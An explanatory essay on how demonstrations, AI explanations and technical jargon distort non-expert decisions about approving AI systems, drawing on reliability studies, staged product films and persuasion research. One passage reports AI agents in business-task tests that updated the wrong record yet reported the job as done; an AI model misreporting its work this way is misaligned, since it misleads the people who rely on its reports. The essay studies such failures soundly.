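# Persuasive presentation of AI and the judgement of non-expert decision makers

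## What does it mean for a presentation to distort a decision about AI?

Executives, hospital managers, legislators and regulators decide whether to approve, buy or restrict artificial intelligence (AI) systems for an organisation or a country, but most lack the training to test them. These non-expert decision makers, even if they are excellent lawyers or physicians, have to judge an AI system by what other people show and tell them. Much of this material consists of demonstrations, in which a presenter shows the system at work, live or on film, usually on tasks the presenter has chosen. The rest consists of technical briefings, the system's own answers, and explanations, which are the reasons a system or its seller gives for an output.

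A presentation distorts a decision about AI when it moves the decision maker away from what the evidence about the system warrants. For example, the director of a hospital group might watch a supplier demonstrate software that reads chest scans before deciding whether to sign a contract. The software marks ten scans correctly and gives a clear sentence of reasoning beside each one. The director needs to know how often it will be right on the group's own patients over the next few years. The ten correct readings are a little evidence of that, but the smooth delivery and tidy sentences may be no evidence at all, because a much worse product could have had them too. The distortion can favour the system or count against it. A polished presentation can persuade a director to buy a poor system, an alarming demonstration can make a system look more dangerous than it is, and a director who has sat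 through too many sales pitches may reject software that works.

### Accepting an answer and approving a system

Signing the contract is an approval decision, meaning a decision to buy, deploy, license, release or restrict an AI system. A radiologist who later accepts or rejects the software's reading of a scan is making a different kind of decision, one that is repeated many times a day, and can depart from the software on the next scan. The director decides once, on behalf of staff and patients who never saw the demonstration, and evidence of a mistake may take years to appear and be scattered over thousands of cases.

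Most experiments study the radiologist's kind of choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. In all of them, people could accept or reject the advice and kept the final decision. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. These experiments show how people respond to an answer on a screen, and applying their findings to a minister or a board requires further argument.

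A few recent studies come somewhat closer to the situation of someone approving an AI system. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chat interface with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks, records people's stated willingness to rely on the whole system in later decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people select among AI advisors whose recommendations and reasoning match their own to different degrees, though choosing an advisor to consult is a much smaller step than authorising it to act on other people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) did not tell participants whether their decisions were right, because professionals often get such feedback late or never and must form their attitude to a system from using it. An approver may have even less information, having only watched someone else use the system.

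### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust and reliance are different, but research on AI advice has often conflated them. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) treat trust as an attitude towards a whole system, which develops over time, and reliance as the behaviour of following or overriding its recommendations. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a clerk who is short of time may follow software that he distrusts.

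Accepting a right AI output or rejecting a wrong one is a success. Accepting a wrong output or claim is overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole. Rejecting a right output or claim is underreliance, which can result from distrust after past errors or from overestimating one's own ability. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, and it often leads to overreliance. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right.

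Deciding whether to approve a system has the same four possible outcomes as judging an answer. The director can approve or decline a sound system, and can approve or decline an unsound one.

By these definitions, a rise in trust is not necessarily a distortion. If the director trusted the software less than it deserved, a presentation that raised that trust would have made it more accurate. Suppose that software gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Its users cannot tell which are right, and they accept 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. A better presentation then raises both rates to 90%. The table shows the result and, below it, the result for software that is right only 40 times in 100.

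| Recommendations that are right | Share accepted | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| 80 of 100 | 90% | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| 40 of 100 | 80% | 32 | 8 | 48 | 12 | 44 |
| 40 of 100 | 90% | 36 | 4 | 54 | 6 | 42 |

The same extra acceptance raises the number of correct decisions from 68 to 74 with the better software but lowers it from 44 to 42 with the worse software. Whether the presentation helps users therefore depends on the quality of the software, which is what an approver is trying to find out.

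Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule for people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If p is the share of recommendations that are right and A is the share that people accept, the expected share of correct decisions is pA + (1 − p)(1 − A), or (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A. Each additional percentage point of acceptance therefore changes expected accuracy by 2p − 1 points, which is a gain of 0.6 when p is 80% and a loss of 0.2 when p is 40%. More acceptance raises accuracy only if p is above 50%. Schoeffer and colleagues assume that it is, so the 40% case applies their formula outside their model, but a product might perform that badly on patients quite unlike those in its tests. The formula also holds only for choices between two options, because when there are more, rejecting a wrong answer does not identify the right one.

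In the second row of the table, 18 of the 26 mistakes are wrong recommendations that people accepted, so a researcher who counted mistakes would diagnose overreliance. Yet accepting every recommendation would produce more correct decisions, 80 in all. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to this contradiction in published experiments: the team of human and AI does worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, while most of the lost performance comes from accepting bad advice. They therefore separate how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree from how well the person picks out the cases in which the AI is the better guide. They also measure both in terms of the harm that mistakes do. Going from 80% to 90% acceptance of the better software removes eight wrongful rejections and adds two wrongful acceptances.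 If a wrongful acceptance does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, as a missed tumour might, the change does more harm than good.

Another example from Schoeffer and colleagues shows why it matters which recommendations a person accepts. An AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven. If those are the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person accepts all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, only four decisions are correct. The acceptance rate is 70% in both cases, so a study that reports only that people accepted more or trusted more leaves out whether they accepted the right recommendations, which determines whether the presentation helped them.

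Real data can closely resemble the worked example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations changed people's readiness to follow the advice by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, so the gain is not evidence that people became better at spotting errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that showing people the AI's prediction made them more accurate, and that adding an explanation then increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

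*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) asked 283 people to predict whether Portuguese students would finish university or drop out. The participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases they spent under five seconds on that second step, and those who took longest were, if anything, less accurate. The researchers had set the AI to be right 73% of the time, so participants could have gained this much by following its suggestions with very little scrutiny. They had no way of knowing that it was more accurate than they were, because nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

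### Why surface cues work

Even a capable, conscientious person like the hospital director can rely on the surface of a presentation, and psychology has a standard account of why. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message changes minds. People on the central route weigh the arguments themselves, while people on the peripheral route respond to a cue, such as an expert source or the number of arguments. How much people elaborate, or think carefully about the substance, depends on their motivation and ability. When either falls, cues have more influence.

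For decisions about AI, the important factor is the ability to examine a message. A citizen who hears a finance minister propose a tax reform can, with enough effort, recalculate her own taxes under the new rules, but a director cannot check a neural network this way, however much is at stake. Petty and Cacioppo write that a highly motivated person who lacks this ability may have to rely on the credibility of the message's source. They add that attitudes formed from cues fade sooner than attitudes formed from arguments, but a director who signs a contract within the week is still bound by it after the enthusiasm fades.

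The evidence for the model is decent but imperfect. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, covering 134 effects, that broadly supported the model's central prediction. However, a large replication project, Many Labs 3, failed to reproduce a classic experiment which had found that people who enjoy effortful thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) then tried a revised procedure at nine sites with 1,219 participants and found the effect, though it was much smaller than in the original experiment.

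Researchers also disagree about whether a cue such as the source's credibility is a shortcut at all. In a Bayesian account, which treats belief as a probability that evidence raises or lowers, a speaker's reliability is part of the evidence, and a careful thinker should use it as much as a careless one. Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, compared the two accounts in an experiment with 260 participants, who read about a woman choosing between two products, such as pairs of headphones, and judged how likely she was to take a man's advice. The man's reliability affected their judgements far more than the quality of his argument. Both mattered whether the story described the woman as knowledgeable and keen or as neither, and the description itself made little difference, which fits the Bayesian account better. But the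 participants were predicting someone else's response, and the researchers did not vary the participants' own ability to follow an argument, so the experiment provides rather little evidence about people who lack the knowledge to judge an argument themselves.

Fluency, the ease with which people take in a text or a performance, is a cue they seldom notice using. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements in either black or yellow on a white background. Readers judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the hard-to-read ones at chance. Repetition has a similar effect. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process and this ease feels like truth, though *Illusory implications* (2025) also describes a rival view, that people believe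 whatever they entertain until they make the effort to disbelieve it. Tone of voice is another such cue. In *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) found that a falling pitch makes a speaker sound confident and, under some conditions, more persuasive.

AI systems produce fluent text whether or not they are right, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users mistake this fluency for reliability. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) draws on the elaboration likelihood model to study deliberately misleading AI explanations and measures their effect as a "trust miscalibration gap".

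### When a cue is worth using

Using cues can still be reasonable. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) use Bayes' theorem to show that fluency is a reliable sign of truth if most of the statements a person has met were true. That condition is hard to meet for a buyer whose reading on AI is mostly sales material. *Truth feels easy*, which reports five experiments with 712 participants, adds a further limit. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but true statements had no such advantage when readers did not know whether they were true. Ease of reading follows what a person already believes, so it is little help to the director, who has no beliefs yet about a new AI system.

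On the Bayesian account, the value of any cue as evidence depends on how much more often a good system would produce it than a bad one. Suppose half the products on offer are good enough, and 90% of those could deliver an impressive demonstration. If only 30% of the poor products could do the same, an impressive demonstration should raise the director's confidence from 50% to 75%. If 90% of the poor products could, it should leave confidence at 50%. Selective showing (presenting successes without saying how many attempts there were or how the presenter chose them) brings the proportion of poor products that can impress closer to the proportion of good ones that can.

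A track record does well on this test if it includes failures and comes from work similar to the planned work. A full count of errors is hard to fake for a poor system. But a weaker cue can still compete with a track record. *Make It Short and Easy* (2017) found that people trusted users with simple usernames more, beyond the effect of the users' objective reputation.

Relying on an expert can be just as reasonable if the expert knows the subject and intends not to mislead, two conditions that Madsen and Wong treat separately. The supplier's engineer knows the subject but also has a sale to make. A trusted colleague in the finance department may be honest but lack the knowledge. The director does best to rely on someone who is knowledgeable and honest, and who has tested the software on the hospital's own scans instead of only watching the same demonstration.

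## What does a successful demonstration show?

A successful demonstration proves that a system can do a task at least once under the conditions shown. A buyer also needs to know how often the system will succeed and what else it can do. A demonstration is much weaker evidence on those questions. How much weaker depends on facts that usually only the presenter knows, such as the number of earlier attempts.

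### One success out of how many?

Suppose again that half the products are good, and that a good one succeeds on 90% of scans and a poor one on 30%. One success on a scan that nobody chose for being easy then raises the chance that a product is good from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

Suppose the supplier tried ten cases the day before and shows the director one that worked. A good product will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten cases, but a poor product that works 30% of the time will too, with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If good and poor products were equally likely at the start, the chance that this one is good is now only 1 / (1 + 0.97), or about 51%. The director has learned almost nothing about the product's quality, although the demonstration looked the same as one where the case wasn't chosen for its result.

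| Attempts behind the one success shown | A good product has at least one success | A poor product has at least one success | Chance that the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |

Discarding even a few attempts removes most of the evidence a success provides. If a supplier discards just two, the chance that the product is good falls to 60%. Showing more selected successes adds little, since five of them, each picked from ten attempts, leave the chance at 54%. The director often doesn't know whether a success was the first attempt or the best of ten. If both seem equally likely, the chance is about 60%.

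The result is very different when the viewer chooses the tasks. If the director picks five tasks and the product succeeds at all of them, that outcome is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely from a good product as from a poor one, so the chance that the product is good is above 99%. With one failure the chance falls to 92%, and with two it falls to 36%. These figures assume that the tasks resemble the hospital's real work and are varied, since five nearly identical scans provide little more evidence than one. Real products also come in more than two grades, so a proper acceptance test, with tasks and pass marks fixed in advance, needs many more than five tasks.

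### Possibility and reliability

Current AI agents, which carry out work by operating software, often succeed at a task once but not regularly. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran AI models twenty times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. They judged success by the final state of the company's records. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 51.70% on an average attempt, but only 10.93% on all twenty attempts. A presenter who filmed twenty attempts at each task could therefore show this model succeeding at almost nine tasks in ten, though a customer could rely on it for only about one in ten.

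An audience may not recognise a failure. In some of the failed runs, the agent updated the wrong record or set the wrong status but reported that the job was done. Someone watching the screen would probably have thought these runs had succeeded.

Programming agents show a similar gap with only three attempts. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), their scores fall by a factor of two to three when all three attempts must pass instead of at least one. Researchers with nothing to sell also sometimes omit the number of attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published results too often rest on a single run and that papers too rarely state the number of runs.

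In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures scores the consistency of results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The high score for consistent failure makes sense because a system that always fails at a task cannot mislead anyone with a lucky success.

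A more encouraging case in the later results from Li and colleagues is Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic. It completed 66.50% of the tasks on an average attempt and 47.53% on all twenty attempts, so most of its successes came on tasks it completed every time. A buyer who saw Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B each succeed once could not have told which was more consistent.

Some approval decisions depend on whether a model can do something at all. A regulator, for example, may want to know whether a model can help an attacker break into a computer network. If the model succeeds on only 5% of attempts, an attacker who can try fifty times has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. One selected success can therefore be good evidence for restricting a model, even if it would be poor evidence for buying one, as long as a real attacker could reproduce the conditions of the demonstration.

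### Two staged films

On 6 December 2023, the day it announced its Gemini models, Google released a film called *Hands-on with Gemini*. A person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures, while a voice comments immediately, as if the model were watching and listening. Google then told Bloomberg that it had prompted the model in writing, using still frames from the footage. It did disclose in the video's caption that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, and it published the actual prompts in a blog post, *How it's Made*. The model seems in the film to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but it had actually received three photographs of hands and a typed question with the hint that this was a game.

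The model could identify the game from three photographs and a hint. The film left out the photographs, the hint, the typing and the waiting, so it appeared to show the model following a live scene in conversation, a different and harder ability that the session had not tested. Google also did not say how many prompts it had tried and dropped.

Tesla's film of October 2016 shows one of its cars driving through Californian suburbs to the company's offices. The opening text states that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and that the car is driving itself. The car did make the drive, but Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, later described the preparations in testimony for a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023. Engineers had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, although the system sold to customers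 did not rely on such maps. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and a car trying to park itself had hit a fence in Tesla's car park. Elluswamy said that the film was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", and not what customers could buy in 2016.

Tesla's report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles contains evidence of the attempts missing from the film. The company reported that its test cars had driven 550 miles autonomously on the state's public roads in 2016 and that the system had disengaged 182 times, or about once every three miles. If disengagements came at random, about 5% of nine-mile drives would have none. A crew would then need about twenty tries on average to film an uninterrupted drive, and the film would look the same as one made on the first try.

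### How an audience loses sight of the conditions

Watching either film more closely would not have revealed the missing facts. The sociologist Harry Collins explained why in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988). In one of his cases, from Britain in 1984, the Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at about 100 miles per hour into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of the press and television cameras. The flask held, and the board presented this as proof that transporting the fuel was safe. Collins distinguishes an experiment, whose outcome is uncertain, from a demonstration, in which skilled people arrange conditions that they already expect to work. Viewers felt they had seen for themselves that the transport was safe. But Greenpeace disputed how the board had set up the collision, and only a specialist could have judged which details of the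 set-up mattered.

In a software demonstration, the presenter also acts a part. Wally Smith's *Theatre of Use* (2009) analyses such events as a kind of theatre in which the presenter plays a user doing an ordinary job and the audience follows the story of the job getting done. The presenter has chosen the data and rehearsed a path through the software that avoids its weak points, but this preparation isn't part of the story, so the audience doesn't see it. A hospital director, for example, sees a radiologist working through a morning's patients and is unlikely to wonder how the supplier chose them.

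Claude Rosental, in *The Demonstration Society* (2021), argues that people use demonstrations for much more than proof, including to attract funding, open negotiations and steer projects. When a demonstration is also the start of a business relationship, asking for a list of failures can be awkward. A presenter who controls the conditions is not necessarily being dishonest. Anyone with twenty minutes has to choose what to show, and scientists control conditions in the laboratory too. But scientists are supposed to report their conditions so that others can vary them.

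### From one task to another

Even when a success wasn't specially selected for the demonstration, a director who sees it still has to guess what else the system can do. Such guesses usually work for people, because someone who can do calculus can also add. But AI systems have a "jagged frontier", meaning that a system can do one task well and fail at another that looks similar. The term goes back to a 2023 experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users getting a crisp, correct answer to one question, then a plausible and confident wrong answer to a similar one. A model can therefore be hard to use well even if it is very good on average.

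In Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded on 68.62% of attempts at retail tasks and 8.30% of attempts at car insurance tasks, although both involve looking up a customer, checking a policy and changing a record. An insurance executive who had watched it handle a shop's refunds could easily have expected it to handle claims. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) also notes that performance can collapse as problems get more complex, which is a reason to be wary of a demonstration on a small, tidy example.

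In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people online how likely a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text, was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict much of the pattern from the text of the questions. BERT's predictions also suggest that people change their minds more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

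The researchers then compared eight models with these expectations. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, the expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For a cautious user who requires 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392. This suggests that a stronger model can create more false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but the evidence is weak because the gap is only 0.013 and the expectations in this comparison were BERT's estimates rather than people's actual answers.

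The individual failures are more convincing. The model Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which football player had swapped places with whom, then failed on an almost identically worded question. It also worked out an economic quantity, then got a sum wrong. In each case, seeing the right answer made people more confident about the question that the model then failed.

Vafa and colleagues also explain how a better model can do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries the first may see its limits and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. A user who tries the second may conclude that it is good at mathematics in general and give it all three kinds of question. If it gets equal numbers of each, it will be wrong a third of the time.

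### Judging a machine as if it were a person

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) offers the explanation that people make such errors because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. In its test of 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how many people could solve it. Participants nevertheless expected it to do better on problems that people find easy, though human difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected their predictions about another person. Seeing ChatGPT fail on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail on a hard one, and seeing it solve a hard problem raised their expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one. A presenter who wants to impress an audience therefore has reason to choose a task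 that people find difficult.

Experience was of limited help. In a further experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. The AI succeeded on 66% of both easy and hard problems, while the humans succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to choose humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

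The final choice covered ten problems of each type, so the best policy would give 14.4 right answers on average. Using AI for everything would give 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1. Too much faith in the AI was a mistake, but in this experiment too little would have lost more than three times as many right answers.

A bizarre error in a demonstration can also put viewers off a good system, for the same reason that a difficult feat can win them over to a poor one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some were mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were mistakes that no person would make. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, against 49% of the rest. Yet parents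 had rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers as highly useful.

People also tend to think of an AI as having one general level of ability. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how another person or an AI system had done on the same questions. The researchers had chosen AI systems whose accuracy on each topic was close to people's. Participants still expected the AI's scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's would. Most of them saw the true score after every set of 12 questions, and they learned some of the differences between topics. But after 16 sets, their estimates still did not fully reflect the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

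This habit extends to tasks without a right answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, for example about risk or sharing money, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Good predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's own choices than to the model's. Individuals also expected the model to choose much as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better.

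In their mathematical model of delegation, this misperception means that an improvement in AI can leave users worse off. The loss from delegating grows with the square of the AI's bias, so a user who perceives only half of the bias expects only a quarter of the loss. Suppose this user would lose 1 unit, in effort and error, by deciding for herself and 5 units by delegating. She expects to lose 1.25 by delegating, so she keeps the decision. If developers then improve the AI so that the loss from delegating falls to 3, she expects to lose only 0.75, so she delegates and loses 3 instead of 1. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is relevant to any director who assumes that a system will make the hospital's trade-offs the way the director would.

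### Does this hold for newer models?

The systems in these experiments are old. Kelly and colleagues used UnifiedQA and other early question-answering methods, Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5, and the strongest model in the comparison by Vafa and colleagues was GPT-4. Newer models have mastered many of the tasks on which these failed, but the habits of the people who judge them seem to have changed less. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. A participant who left one task with 10 points more belief in the assistant's accuracy started the next with 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as an error, which is too strict for real systems because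 their abilities are related to some extent. In this experiment, however, accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the next.

People and models also still differ in which questions they find hard, although human difficulty is a better guide than it was for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which none of the three human judgements was correct. In Japanese quizzes, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that models had more trouble than people with numerical answers and with answers that have no Wikipedia entry, two features that a viewer would hardly think to check for.

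A short trial of the product may not erase a first impression. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Participants first read a page that described the model accurately or as a stronger or weaker one. Before using it, those who read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the deflated one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the work depended on the real model, not the description, and did not predict how people's impressions changed.

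### The risk of discounting every demonstration

Demonstrations can also correct outdated beliefs. AI has advanced so quickly that a viewer who dismisses every impressive demonstration will soon greatly underestimate it. In figures from Li and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 8.30% of attempts at car insurance tasks, and the later Claude Opus 5 on 65.80%. An executive who had seen the earlier model fail and then dismissed a demonstration of its successor as a trick would have been badly wrong. Similarly, in May 2024, only five months after its staged film, Google showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that really did talk about what was in view of a phone's camera. Google stated that it had filmed this demonstration in continuous takes and in real time.

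People may also be slow to learn from what they see. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model of improving technology, people who judge AI by human standards adopt it too late and then use it for too many tasks.

A viewer can allow for selection without ignoring the demonstration. Suppose the director initially assigns a 50% chance that no product can read these scans at all, a 25% chance that this one is poor (right 30% of the time), and a 25% chance that it is good (right 90% of the time). A genuine success, even one picked from ten attempts, rules out the first possibility and raises the chance that the product is good from 25% to about 51%. A director who refused to learn from selected successes would therefore be far too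 pessimistic. An unselected success would raise the chance to 75%.

The newest product may not be better at the buyer's own task. In tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 46.55% of attempts at car insurance tasks, while the company's older GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.65%. An insurer that chose the newer model only because AI is generally improving would have picked the wrong one, and could have found this out by testing both on its own claims.

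## Does technical language make a weak claim more convincing?

A supplier might tell a hospital director that its software finds more tumours because it is better at recognising them, which is a circular explanation. Psychologists have tested whether adding an irrelevant technical sentence makes such explanations more appealing, mostly using neuroscience. People tend to rate an explanation higher when it includes irrelevant scientific detail, which psychologists call the seductive allure effect.

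The psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues published the original experiments in 2008. They described 18 psychological phenomena and wrote four explanations of each. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Each type appeared both with and without neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation.

One of the phenomena was the "curse of knowledge", which makes people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it, when only 50% do. The table paraphrases the four explanations from a later study, *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), where they are lightly edited.

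| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People find it hard to take another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| With neuroscience | Brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take another person's point of view, and so on. | Brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more errors about what others know, and so on. |

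The sentence about brain scans names a place in the brain but does not explain why knowing a fact should distort a guess about other people.

Weisberg's team asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts to rate how satisfying they found good and circular explanations, with and without irrelevant neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But adding irrelevant neuroscience made the circular explanations more satisfying to novices and students. It did not improve the experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

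### Why an irrelevant sentence helps

Adding a sentence of neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of length and neuroscience in a study of 322 people. Both independently raised the ratings, so length could not explain the whole effect.

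Other sciences can have the same appeal. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes the researchers' earlier experiment on six fields, from physics to social science. Participants gave higher ratings to explanations that included irrelevant language from the next more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. The effect was somewhat stronger for neuroscience added to psychology. The paper also cites an experiment by Eriksson in which bogus mathematics improved readers' ratings of research abstracts.

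These results suggest that people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. This preference is often sensible, since many good scientific explanations take this form. But people don't always favour the most basic science available. When the same researchers asked 82 people which methods would help to answer various scientific questions, most chose methods from the question's own field or the one just below it. Describing AI software in terms of layers, parameters or chips also focuses on what a product is made of rather than what it does, so it could well have a similar appeal.

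One objection is that the extra detail may have improved the explanations. A reader might reasonably take a mention of brain scans as a sign that somebody had studied the phenomenon closely. Neuroscientists who checked the original material agreed that the added detail did not explain the findings, but a detail can be evidence of care without explaining anything. In a sales document, though, technical detail is weak evidence of care, since any supplier can add a sentence about neural networks.

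### How large is the effect?

Brain images turned out to be much less persuasive than early reports suggested. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that a brain image made a summary of research more credible, while a bar graph did not. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the image raised ratings by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, also found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive.

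The evidence that written neuroscience persuades readers is stronger. In a meta-analysis, Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations from laypeople. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readers' ratings differ), or 0.20 without eight outlying results.

Neuroscience also had a larger effect on people's opinion of an explanation than on their belief in its conclusion. With the outliers removed, the effect was 0.28 standard deviations when people rated how good or satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it, and 0.09 when they rated how convincing a claim was or how far they agreed with it.

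Even a small effect can matter when a proposal is borderline. Suppose half of a large group of directors would rate a proposal good enough to approve, and their ratings follow a bell curve. Raising every rating by 0.28 standard deviations would increase the share who approve from 50% to 61%, while raising them by 0.09 would increase it to 54%. For a weak proposal that only 5% would otherwise approve, the larger increase would bring the share to 9%. Approving a proposal is more like agreeing with a claim than enjoying an explanation, so the smaller effect is probably the better estimate.

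Technical language could still do harm indirectly by making people feel that they understand more. In an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience raised readers' own ratings of how well they understood a study by 0.94 standard deviations but did not make them better at finding its flaw. A director who feels that he understands a system may see less need to have it tested.

Technical language may sway people more when they compare two texts side by side, as buyers often do with competing bids. In the meta-analysis, adding neuroscience had an effect of 0.28 standard deviations when people saw versions with and without it, and 0.18 when they saw only one version. In an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation when people had just seen a version without it, but had no effect when they saw the version with the image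 first.

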